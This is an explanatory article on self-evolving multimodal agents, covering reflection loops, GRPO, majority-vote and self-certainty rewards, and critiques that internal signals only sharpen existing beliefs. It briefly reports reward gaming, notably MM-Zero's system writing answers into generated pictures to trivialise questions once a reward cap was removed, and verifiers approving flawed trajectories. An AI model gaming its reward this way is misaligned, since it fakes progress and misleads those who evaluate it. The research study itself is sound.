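# Self-evolution of multimodal agents through self-reflection, and the limits of loops that rely only on internal signals

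## How a multimodal agent learns from its own trajectories

A multimodal agent is a language model that reads images, screens, video or camera frames as well as text, and acts over one or more steps to complete a task. Such agents answer questions about diagrams, operate websites and desktop software, edit pictures and control robot arms. They usually learn from material that people prepared, such as demonstrations, answer keys and ratings. Self-evolution is an attempt to rely less on that material. The agent attempts tasks, reviews the records of its attempts and uses what it finds to change its own weights, memory or skills in ways that last after the task ends.

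Researchers call this review "reflection". Most of the disagreement about self-evolution concerns where reflection gets its information. An agent that evaluates its own work might learn from its mistakes or just repeat them more consistently.

### One attempt and its record

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) discusses a task in which a web agent must put the least expensive opaque phone case in a shopping cart. Marking the attempt is harder than it looks, because it is unclear whether the agent must sort by price and how opaque the case must be. In a simple version with an invented failure, a user tells a screen agent to buy the cheapest opaque phone case. The agent searches for "phone case", sorts the results by price, opens the first one and pays, but the photo on the product page shows a transparent case.

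The record of this attempt, called a trajectory, contains every screenshot the agent saw, every click and keystroke, and the final state of the shop. We write it as the sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, where each $s$ is a state and each $a$ is an action. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action given the task and the history so far. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses, and learning can change only the policy's probabilities.

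Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, counts an agent as multimodal only if its core model directly takes in or produces something other than text. An agent that reads a web page through its HTML code is text-only, even if the page contains pictures. This distinction matters for the phone case because the word "transparent" may not appear in the listing.

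### One round of the loop

A round is one pass through four steps:

1. **Choose tasks.** A sampler draws a batch of goals, say twenty shopping requests. It may draw from a fixed list, favour requests that the agent has failed before, or let the agent invent new ones.
2. **Attempt them.** The current policy tries each request, often several times.
3. **Judge the attempts.** A verifier scores each trajectory or comments on it. The verifier may be the same model, another model or a program.
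4. **Update the agent.** A training algorithm adjusts the weights, or some component writes a lesson, a skill or a new prompt.

The updated agent then starts the next round. Jiang writes the last step as $A_{k+1} = f(A_k, H_k, D_k, V(D_k))$, meaning that the new agent depends on the old one, the history, the new batch of trajectories and the feedback on that batch. In that round, $V$ is the update's only source of information about the real goal.

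Attempts vary greatly in the time and effort they take. Answering a question about a diagram takes a single pass of text generation. Jiang collects reports that screen agents take 2.5 to 4 seconds per step, with some episodes lasting tens of minutes. A robot also needs someone or something to reset the scene.

### Correction that vanishes and change that lasts

Suppose the agent notices, just before paying, that the case in the photo is clear. It goes back and picks another. The user gets the right case, but the next attempt starts from the same weights and the same memory, and the same slip is as likely as before. Jiang excludes this kind of self-correction from self-evolution and sets five conditions for the term:

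- autonomy: no person supplies goals, actions, feedback or approval once the loop is running, though people may prepare answer keys and checking programs beforehand;
- freshness: the experience comes from the current policy and not from a fixed dataset;
- durability: the update survives the end of the episode;
- recurrence: the loop runs more than once, and each round's output is the next round's agent;
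- self-reference: the agent itself supplies at least one of the tasks, the feedback or the update.

Jiang calls a loop "fixed" if it meets every condition except self-reference. This definition of self-evolution is narrower than some earlier usage, which also counts learning from rule-based rewards on a fixed set of tasks. None of the conditions requires the agent to improve, so an agent that gets worse every round can still be self-evolving.

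In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish updates to an agent's model weights from updates to its scaffold, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They describe weight updates as slower but more stable, and scaffold updates as faster and easier to undo.

In the memory system *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026), one small model keeps temporary notes and image crops while an agent works on a single question, and another saves lessons in a permanent bank. To test the bank by itself, the researchers froze it, switched off the per-question notes and allowed one attempt per question. Average scores over eleven benchmarks were 1.7 to 4.9 points higher than those of the same agents without memory, and the agents' weights never changed.

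### What reflection can add

The agent can use reflection on the phone-case trajectory in three ways. It can score the attempt as a failure because the case is transparent. It can locate the faulty step, which was paying without checking the photo, since the search and the sorting were fine. It can also write a lesson, such as "look at the product photo before buying, because the cheapest result may not match the description".

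Each job can go wrong on its own. A reviewer that mistakes the clear case for an opaque one will approve the purchase and write nothing useful. A reviewer that rejects the purchase may still wrongly blame the sorting. Even if it identifies the right step, its lesson may be too narrow to help, such as "do not buy the first result".

Andrade and colleagues tested self-reflection on VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites. After each attempt, they gave the model its own screenshots and actions, along with a verifier's score. They prompted it to suggest possible reasons for the outcome, then write a reflection to help with a new attempt from scratch. The success rate rose by up to 21 percentage points after three rounds when scripts with access to the site's internal state supplied the score. The gains soon levelled off when a multimodal model supplied the score instead, which they attribute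 to agreement bias, the tendency of such verifiers to approve flawed trajectories. Both conditions used the same reflecting model, so the difference came from the score.

### Group-relative updates

A lesson in memory changes what the model reads. Training changes the model itself, and a widely used recipe for it is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and a verifier gives each a reward $r_i$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

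$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

Suppose the agent tries the phone-case task eight times. It buys the right opaque case twice, earning a reward of 1 each time, and the transparent one six times, earning 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. This gives each success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the update favours the two successes.

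To keep each update small, the objective caps how much an answer can gain from a shift in its probability within that update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer should have scored. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, which saves memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO, with 64 samples per question and a separately trained reward model as verifier, raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

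In the formula's basic form, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. The update therefore makes every step of the six failed shopping attempts less likely, including the sensible search and sorting, and does not locate the faulty step as a good reflection would. *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewards for individual steps, but these need a verifier that can judge steps.

If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version with a small constant in the denominator, which prevents division by zero in this case. For success-or-failure rewards, Jiang measures the available information by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's chance of success on the task. This value is highest when $p$ is one half and zero for tasks the agent always or never solves, which is why the choice of tasks matters so much.

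Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback, because it gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards barely vary (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65, compared with 0.875 without the division. Dropping the division removes this bias but also weakens the signal from hard questions that the model has only just begun to solve.

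The advantage calculation does not depend on where the rewards come from. If a verifier accepted the transparent case and rejected the opaque one in the same eight attempts, the six wrong purchases would each have an advantage of +0.58 and the two right ones −1.73. A majority-vote reward would produce this result because it rewards agreement with the most common answer. Training would run as smoothly as before, but it would make the agent more likely to buy the wrong case.

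### Internal signals and external grounding

An internal signal is feedback computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities, such as its confidence, the agreement among its answers, or its rating of its own attempt. External grounding is feedback that depends on something outside the model, such as a tool's result, a program, an answer key or the state of the environment. In the phone case example, agreement among the eight attempts is an internal signal, while a script that looks up the purchased item in the shop's database and checks its listed material provides external grounding.

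Some feedback combines external and internal signals. When a model judges the final screenshot, the evidence comes from the shop, but the verdict comes from the model. A model that mistook a clear case for an opaque one while shopping may well make the same mistake while judging.

Whole systems mix the two kinds more freely, because the tasks, the feedback and the update can each come from a different source, and Jiang records each source separately. In VisPlay, a system for visual reasoning, the model invents questions about images and uses votes among its own answers as feedback, while the images and the training algorithm come from outside. SimpleVLA-RL, which trains robot policies, uses a fixed list of tasks, a simulator's check for success and a standard training algorithm. The agent supplies none of the three, so Jiang classes SimpleVLA-RL as a fixed loop. In ExpeL, the agent supplies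 the update, because the acting model distils its trajectories into written insights for later tasks.

Jiang also treats a frozen copy of the starting model as part of the agent, reasoning that a copy shares the original's preferences. A different vision-language model, fixed in advance, counts as an outside judge. Such a judge can still be wrong, and it may have only the same screenshot as the agent to work from.

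### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) set the early pattern for verbal reflection with a system for text-only agents. The system's weights never change. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the trajectory, and a Self-Reflection model uses the trajectory, the score and earlier lessons to write a new one. The new lesson goes into a memory that usually holds one to three entries. The Actor retries the task with those lessons in its prompt until the Evaluator passes an attempt or the trials run out.

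One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and twice tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. In its reflection, the agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. That diagnosis is doubtful, but the agent also noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the next trial it went straight there and succeeded.

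The Evaluator differed from task to task, and so did its dependence on the outside world:

| Task | What judged the attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | A hand-written rule that flags repeated actions or more than 30 steps; in a variant, a language model's verdict | The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks with the rule |
| HotPotQA (questions over Wikipedia) | Exact match with the answer key | Accuracy rose by 14 points when the agent had the relevant passages |
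| HumanEval (Python programs) | Up to six tests that the model wrote and an interpreter ran | Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% |
| MBPP (Python programs) | The same kind of tests | Accuracy fell from 80% to 77% |

Most of this feedback comes at least partly from outside the model. ALFWorld also signals when a task is complete. On HotPotQA, the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong according to the answer key, so a bad revision could never replace a correct answer. For programming, the model wrote the tests and the programs were actually run against them, so the reliability of the feedback depended on the quality of the tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed all of the model's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and Shinn and colleagues attribute the poor MBPP result to that difference.

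They also tested the system with parts removed, using 50 hard programming problems in Rust. The base model solved 60%. Adding tests without written reflection left the score at 60%, adding reflection without tests lowered it to 52%, and adding both raised it to 68%. They suggest that without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program already worked, so it kept editing programs that did. The sample is small, and each 8-point difference represents only four problems, but the results suggest that written reflection helped only when the code had been run against tests.

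Reflexion did worst on WebShop, a simulated online shop and the task closest to the phone case. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials on 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were not useful. They attribute this to the need for varied exploration and to shop search engines' difficulty with ambiguous queries. Jiang counts Reflexion as self-evolving but notes that each reflection serves only the task that produced it, so the agent would not have a lesson about phone cases when a user asks for an opaque shower curtain.

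### Three views of the loop

Some researchers hold that a model's own signals, such as agreement among its answers or its judgement of its own work, can produce lasting improvement. Others argue that these signals only reinforce the answers the model already tends to give, so training further entrenches any error common to most of its attempts. A third group holds that reflection corrects errors reliably only with evidence from outside the model, such as an executable test, a tool's result or the recorded state of the shop.

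## The case that a model's own signals are enough

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A shopping agent that fails to find an opaque phone case may still recognise, when it looks at the product photo again, that the case in the basket is transparent. Researchers who favour internal signals argue that an agent can therefore train itself by making many attempts, keeping those it judges to be good and learning from them. They also argue that agreement among attempts is evidence of correctness, even if nobody has checked any of them. This holds if the model's mistakes are independent, because they then scatter over many wrong answers while its correct answers coincide.

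Labels are scarce, which is a practical reason to rely on a model's own signals. Images are plentiful online, but a person has to write a question about each one and work out the answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, argue that large-scale annotation becomes impractical as tasks grow in number and difficulty. Even with an answer key, a program has to compare the model's answer with the reference, and these programs make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

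### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the improvement a model can obtain by filtering its own outputs with its own judgment. Suppose that $u(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ is correct and 0 if it is not, and that $v(y)$ is 1 if the model approves the answer. For answers drawn from the policy,

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}[u(y) \mid v(y) = 1] - \mathbb{E}[u(y)].$$

The first term is the accuracy of the approved answers, and the second is the accuracy of all of them. If the model is right with probability $p$, approves correct answers at rate $t$ and approves wrong answers at rate $f$, the accuracy after filtering is

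$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

This exceeds $p$ whenever $t$ is greater than $f$, so the judge can make many mistakes and still be useful, as long as it approves correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose two of eight attempts at the phone-case task succeed. A judge that approves both successes and two of the six failures leaves four attempts, half of them correct. The original share was a quarter, so the gap is 25 percentage points. A judge that approves everything has a gap of zero. Training on the approved attempts should then make the next model more likely to produce correct answers that the current one can recognise but often fails to produce.

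The gap is modest in small models. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports the relative gap as a percentage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When Qwen-1.5 models reasoned about an answer before judging it right or wrong, the gap was −0.07% at half a billion parameters, 3.98% at seven billion and 3.43% at 72 billion. With a multiple-choice verdict, it was 7.46% at seven billion parameters but −6.09% at 14 billion, so filtering made the larger model's answers worse. How the model is asked for a verdict evidently matters as much as its size. Combining methods can also help. For a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gap was 5.04% with the multiple-choice verdict, 2.78% with a reasoned score and 7.68% with both.

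### Votes, certainty and self-judgment

**Majority vote.** The model answers the same question $N$ times, and the most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, meaning an answer that training treats as correct:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[y_i = \hat{y}].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose five of eight answers are A. Each A earns a reward of 1 and the other three answers earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Under GRPO, the group-relative training method described earlier, each A has an advantage of about +0.77 and each other answer about −1.29, so the update makes A more likely.

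A majority vote usually needs only a plurality. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer appears only 10% of the time. Most of the model's individual answers are wrong, but a vote over enough samples will almost always pick the right one. This is the strongest argument for internal signals, because the model's set of answers contains a better answer than it usually gives.

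**Certainty.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. If it concentrates that probability on a few tokens, it is certain in a measurable sense. One measure is negative entropy, $\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which rises towards zero as the probability concentrates on one token. Another is self-certainty, which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, write for the token at position $t$ as

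$$c_t = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \log\big(|\mathcal{V}|\, p(v)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. This measures how far the prediction is from treating all tokens as equally likely. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.43, and 0.97 with three times 0.01 gives about 2.08. Averaging over all the tokens in an answer gives a reward for the whole answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes a cheaper relative, token confidence, which is the negative average log-probability of only the $k$ most likely tokens.

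Intuitor uses average self-certainty as its only reward. Lu and colleagues found that its accuracy rose early in training and then declined, so they designed a more selective signal. Their method sorts the certainty scores within each answer, averages them over several windows from the most to the least certain, and compares answers window by window. An answer earns a reward of 1 only if it beats at least three quarters of the eligible answers to the same question. They trained three small text models on mathematics problems and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score rose from 24.02% to 39.19%, compared with 36.09% for GRPO with the correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B also scored higher than it did when trained with correct answers (45.29% against 43.81%), but Llama-3.2-3B scored lower (26.17% against 27.55%). These results suggest that a well-designed certainty signal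 can compete with correct answers as a source of reward, at least in small text models.

**Self-judgment.** Here the model reads the question and its own answer and says whether the answer is good. The reward can be its verdict, a score or the probability it gives to a favourable verdict:

$$r(y) = P_\theta(\text{“correct”} \mid x, y),$$

where $x$ is the question and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Self-judgment can assess a long explanation or a sequence of clicks, for which a vote may be meaningless. Its value depends directly on the gap, because a judge that approves wrong answers as readily as right ones adds no information.

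Methods labelled "self-reward" sometimes rely on other models too. In *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) score a model's explanation on five properties, including whether its steps are consistent and whether its words match regions of the image. They report that the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, rose from 74.8 to 81.4 after training with these scores. The training uses no correct answers, but separate frozen models, including an object detector, compute the scores. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a model can improve without labels than that it can improve without outside help.

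### How a wrong label can give mostly right rewards

Zuo and colleagues turned the vote into a training method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) and tested it on text problems. For each problem, the model wrote 64 answers, the vote set the label, and GRPO trained the model on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model trained on the test questions without their answers, but training on one benchmark also raised scores on others.

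The trained model can outperform its initial vote. In one run on AMC, another set of competition problems, the average accuracy of single answers after training was more than 20 points higher than that of a 16-answer vote at the start. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to repeating the vote throughout training, since the votes improve as the model does. On MATH-500, the method performed nearly as well as training on the test set with the correct answers, which they included as a deliberately unfair comparison.

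On AIME 2024, however, the vote was right on only 37% of the questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain the improvement by distinguishing this label accuracy from reward accuracy, which is the share of individual rewards that match what an answer key would have given. Reward accuracy was 92%.

A small example shows how both figures can hold. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model answers 7, 7, 3, 5, 9, 12, 15 and 20. The vote picks 7 as the label, so both 7s are wrongly rewarded and the 12 wrongly gets no reward. The other five answers differ from 7 and get no reward, as they would with an answer key, because they are also wrong. Five of the eight rewards are therefore correct even though the label is wrong.

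More generally, if a wrong winner takes a share $q_w$ of the answers and the correct answer takes a share $q_c$, the rewards on that question are right in a fraction $1 - q_w - q_c$ of cases. If the label is right, all the rewards are right. With 37% of labels correct, an overall reward accuracy of 92% means that

$$0.92 = 0.37 + 0.63\,(1 - s),$$

where $s$ is the average of $q_w + q_c$ over the mislabelled questions. This gives $s \approx 0.13$, so the wrong winner and the correct answer together made up only about an eighth of the answers to those questions. That fits what Zuo and colleagues saw in the outputs, where the most frequent answer accounted for just 16.6% of the base model's predictions.

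Reward accuracy can make the vote look more reliable than it is, though. A model that guessed at random among thousands of numbers would have a reward accuracy near 100%, because almost all its answers would be wrong and earn no reward. Zuo and colleagues note that weaker models can get more accurate rewards. GRPO also gives extra weight to rare rewards, so in the example it strongly reinforces 7 and treats the correct 12 like any other answer that lost the vote. Scattered errors explain why many rewards are still correct when the label is wrong, but the improvement more plausibly comes from the questions on which the vote was right.

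Other work suggests that training can succeed even when many rewards are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%. The experiment only partly supports the case for voting, because these reversals were random, whereas errors from voting favour answers the model already prefers.

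### VisPlay, step by step

TTRL needs a supply of questions. He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*, have the model write its own, starting from images that carry no questions or answers. They make two copies of a vision-language model. One, the Questioner, writes questions about an image, and the other, the Reasoner, answers them. Each round trains the Questioner first and then the Reasoner:

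1. The Questioner looks at an image and writes a group of $G$ questions.
2. The Reasoner, with its weights frozen, answers each question several times. The share of answers that match the most common one is its confidence, $c$.
3. Each question earns a difficulty reward of $1 - |2c - 1|$. This is 1 if half the answers agree and 0 if they all do. If five of eight agree, it is 0.75.
4. The system groups questions with similar wording and subtracts a diversity penalty of $\lambda |C|/G$, where $|C|$ is the size of the question's group and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A negative total counts as zero, and so does a question in the wrong format.
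5. GRPO updates the Questioner with these rewards.
6. The new Questioner, now frozen, writes a fresh pool of questions. The Reasoner votes on each, and the system keeps those with a confidence between 0.25 and 0.75.
7. The Reasoner answers the remaining questions again, earns 1 for each answer that matches the vote, and updates its weights with GRPO.

The Questioner is rewarded when the Reasoner's answers to a question disagree, even though the Reasoner is rewarded for consistent answers. Without the diversity penalty, the Questioner could earn its reward by repeating one confusing question. The filter then removes questions that the Reasoner already answers consistently. It also removes those where no answer is clearly the most common, because the vote on them is probably noise.

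He and colleagues used images from a collection of 47,000, including charts, medical scans, textbook pages and driving scenes. After one round, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 30.61 to 44.16. When the Reasoner practised on questions from an untrained Questioner, the average rose only to 33.77. Taken at face value, these figures mean most of the gain came from learning to ask better questions.

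However, the printed averages do not match the seven scores beside them, and one benchmark, HallusionBench, strongly affects the result. It uses yes-or-no questions designed to detect when a model misreads or ignores an image. The HallusionBench score rose from 32.81 to 91.80 in the first round.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Printed average | Plain mean of the seven scores | Mean without HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
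| Base model | 30.61 | 30.2 | 29.8 |
| Trained on an untrained Questioner's questions | 33.77 | 39.4 | 35.2 |
| VisPlay, first round | 44.16 | 45.6 | 37.9 |

On the six other benchmarks, the improvement over the base model remains, at about 8 points, but the benefit of training the Questioner shrinks from about 10 points to under 3. The first round also raised the reported average of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 40.41 to 44.53, but that of a third model, MiMo-VL-7B, fell from 43.56 to 43.16. He and colleagues had another language model estimate the accuracy of the first round's pseudo-labels and got 72%. The Reasoner's accuracy on the same questions was much lower, at 39% before training and 44% after, so voting seems to have produced more accurate labels than single answers would have.

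### Changing the vote, the question and the image

A hard vote treats an answer that two of five samples share in the same way as an answer that appears once. Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, argue that this wastes information, because a model's early answers about an image vary so much that clear majorities are rare. They reward each answer by how common it is:

$$r_i = p(y_i)^{\gamma} \times (\text{a penalty for excess length}),$$

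where $p(y_i)$ is the share of samples that give the same answer and $\gamma$ is 0.7. If five answers split three, one and one, the common answer earns about 0.70 and each of the others about 0.32, before any length penalty. A question-writing copy of the model earns most when the entropy of the answers, $H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, is close to 0.90:

$$r^{\text{prop}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(H - 0.90)^2}{2 \times 0.35^2}\right).$$

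With natural logarithms, the three-one-one split has an entropy of 0.95 and gets a reward of 0.99. Five identical answers get about 0.04, and five different answers get about 0.13.

Using roughly 6,000 unlabelled images, this method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, from 84.0% to 86.7%, and improved its scores on all eight benchmarks. A hard-vote reward in the same setting reached 84.6% on ChartQA and lowered five of the eight scores. The gains also depended on which weights were trained, since training small add-on weights gave the 2.7-point rise, while updating every weight gave 0.2. The view that internal signals are enough therefore needs qualifying, because two rewards built from the same five answers can have quite different effects.

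*V-Zero* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hard vote but changes the questions. Its Questioner writes multiple-choice questions with four options, so that the system can compare answers without interpreting free text, and gives its own immediate answer to each. The Solver reasons through each question ten times, and the most common answer wins the vote. If the winning answer matches the immediate one, the Questioner earns $\min(c, 1-c)$, where $c$ is the winner's share of the vote. If they differ, it earns $0.5c$. With eight of ten votes for the winner, the Questioner earns 0.2 if the answers match and 0.4 if they differ. The design favours questions where careful reasoning overturns a first impression, on the assumption that the reasoned answer is better.

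V-Zero trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 4,000 unlabelled images, raising its average over six benchmarks from 49.9 to 51.2 after one round and 51.9 after two. A version trained with GRPO on human-written questions and answers, from the same image collection, scored 50.8. V-Zero's result is striking because it used no human annotation, even though its lead is only 1.1 points. But V-Zero replaced the questions as well as the labels, so its lead may come from more suitable questions and provides little evidence about whether votes are better than human-written answers. When Wang and colleagues trained only the Solver and not the Questioner, the average on general vision tasks fell from the base model's 59.3 to 58.7. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained just 0.7 points in the first round.

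*Sherlock* (2025) comes closer to reflection in the ordinary sense, because it trains a vision-language model to revise its own reasoning. The model first learns to correct itself from 20,000 annotated examples, so it still depends on people at the start. It then builds preference data, in which one response ranks above another, and continues training on it without outside supervision. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the finished model scored 64.1 when it answered directly and 65.4 after revising its answer.

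Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Zero*, remove the images from the list of things that people must provide. They train three copies of one model:

- The Proposer describes a picture, such as a chart, and writes an easy question with its intended answer and a hard question with none.
- The Coder writes a program that draws the picture.
- The Solver answers both questions by looking at the result.

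If the Solver's answers to the easy question match the intended answer, the system treats this as evidence that the picture shows what the Proposer described. This is a form of self-judgment, because one copy of the model checks the others' work. For the hard question, the Solver learns from a majority vote. Qwen3-VL-8B's average score over ten benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 53.0 in the first round and to 54.1 by the third.

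MM-Zero uses no outside images or answers, but it depends on a program that either draws the picture or fails. The easy-question check also needed a limit, so Li and colleagues capped its contribution to the Proposer's reward at 0.5. When they removed the cap, the system increasingly wrote the answers into the pictures as text. This made the questions trivial, so the copies agreed more often, and the third-round score was 52.3.

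### What the argument needs

All these designs depend on being able to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy with numbers and multiple-choice letters. Jiang calls this property output equivalence and finds no counterpart to voting in robot manipulation, because no check can show that two sequences of movements amount to the same answer.

The shopping agent has the same problem. One attempt may search for the phone case and sort by price, while another browses a category page, and both may end with the same purchase. Their clicks would not match, so a vote would have to compare the purchased items, which requires a reliable record of each purchase. For a request such as "make this photo look warmer", there is no obvious way to group even the final results. Using the model's certainty or its judgment of its own work avoids the need to match answers. However, the gains Lu and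 colleagues got from using certainty were on text questions in mathematics and science, and a model judging its own edit has to assess the photo correctly.

Voting also needs a model whose favoured answer is usually correct. When the favoured answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong. If each answer to a yes-or-no question is independently right with probability 0.6, a majority vote over five answers is right about 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 about 85%. If the probability is 0.4, those figures fall to 32% and 15%.

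*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may favour a different answer by chance. Drawing more samples corrects only the second error. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most frequent answer is especially likely to be wrong on complex reasoning tasks, where a majority can reflect a systematic bias. For example, an agent that mistakes a transparent case for an opaque one may do so on every attempt, so its wrong answers would agree rather than scatter as independent errors would.

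The TTRL results fit this condition. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest problems and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They conclude that the method fails if the model lacks the prior knowledge a task requires.

The condition applies to each question separately, so a high average score doesn't guarantee that it holds for every question. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore tracks each problem during training, recording how dominant the leading answer is and how often the pseudo-label changes. It describes the reward from voting as reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority. A model that favours the right answer on 70% of its questions can improve on those and become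 more consistently wrong on the other 30%, an effect that critics of internal loops call sharpening.

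## The case that internal loops only sharpen existing beliefs

Critics of internal loops accept that votes and confidence rewards can raise a model's scores, but they attribute the improvement to sharpening, in which training makes the model's most likely answers even more likely, whether they are right or wrong.

An internal reward is computed from the model's own samples, votes and probabilities, which are the same whichever answer is correct. Whether the correct answer to a question is 7 or 12, the model therefore receives the same update, and an update that moves it toward one answer moves it away from the other. Training on such a reward can succeed only to the extent that the model's preferences already tend to match the truth.

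### Early tests of self-correction

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this still worked when nobody told the model if it was right. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as it was correct. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

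| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Reviews with the answer key | Two reviews without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA (multi-step factual questions) | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
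| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. With the key, a revision could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so even random guessing would raise the score. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, a model that started at 75.8% and then picked at random up to twice from the untried options on each question it missed would reach about 88%, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7% with the key. Huang and colleagues attribute Reflexion's gains on HotpotQA to the same use of the answer key.

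Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a correct one wrong than to fix a wrong one. The researchers tried three wordings of the review request with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none improved on the accuracy of the first answers. They also had three copies of a model debate GSM8K problems for two rounds. The debate used nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

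When a model fails to correct a mistake, it may have missed the mistake or been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and keeping track of swapped objects. They asked five models to find the first wrong step in each solution. GPT-4 did best, with 52.87% correct overall. PaLM 2, checking its own solutions, reached at most 24.65%. Human annotators without special expertise almost always agreed on where the mistake was.

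Next, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of the first mistake and had it rewrite that step and continue from there. On the object-tracking puzzles, this corrected 43.92% of the wrong answers and made 6.67% of the right ones wrong. Rewriting a randomly chosen step corrected only 20.39%. They also simulated imperfect error-finders. On most tasks, the corrections outweighed the new errors once the error-finder was right about 60 to 70% of the time, which is more often than GPT-4 was.

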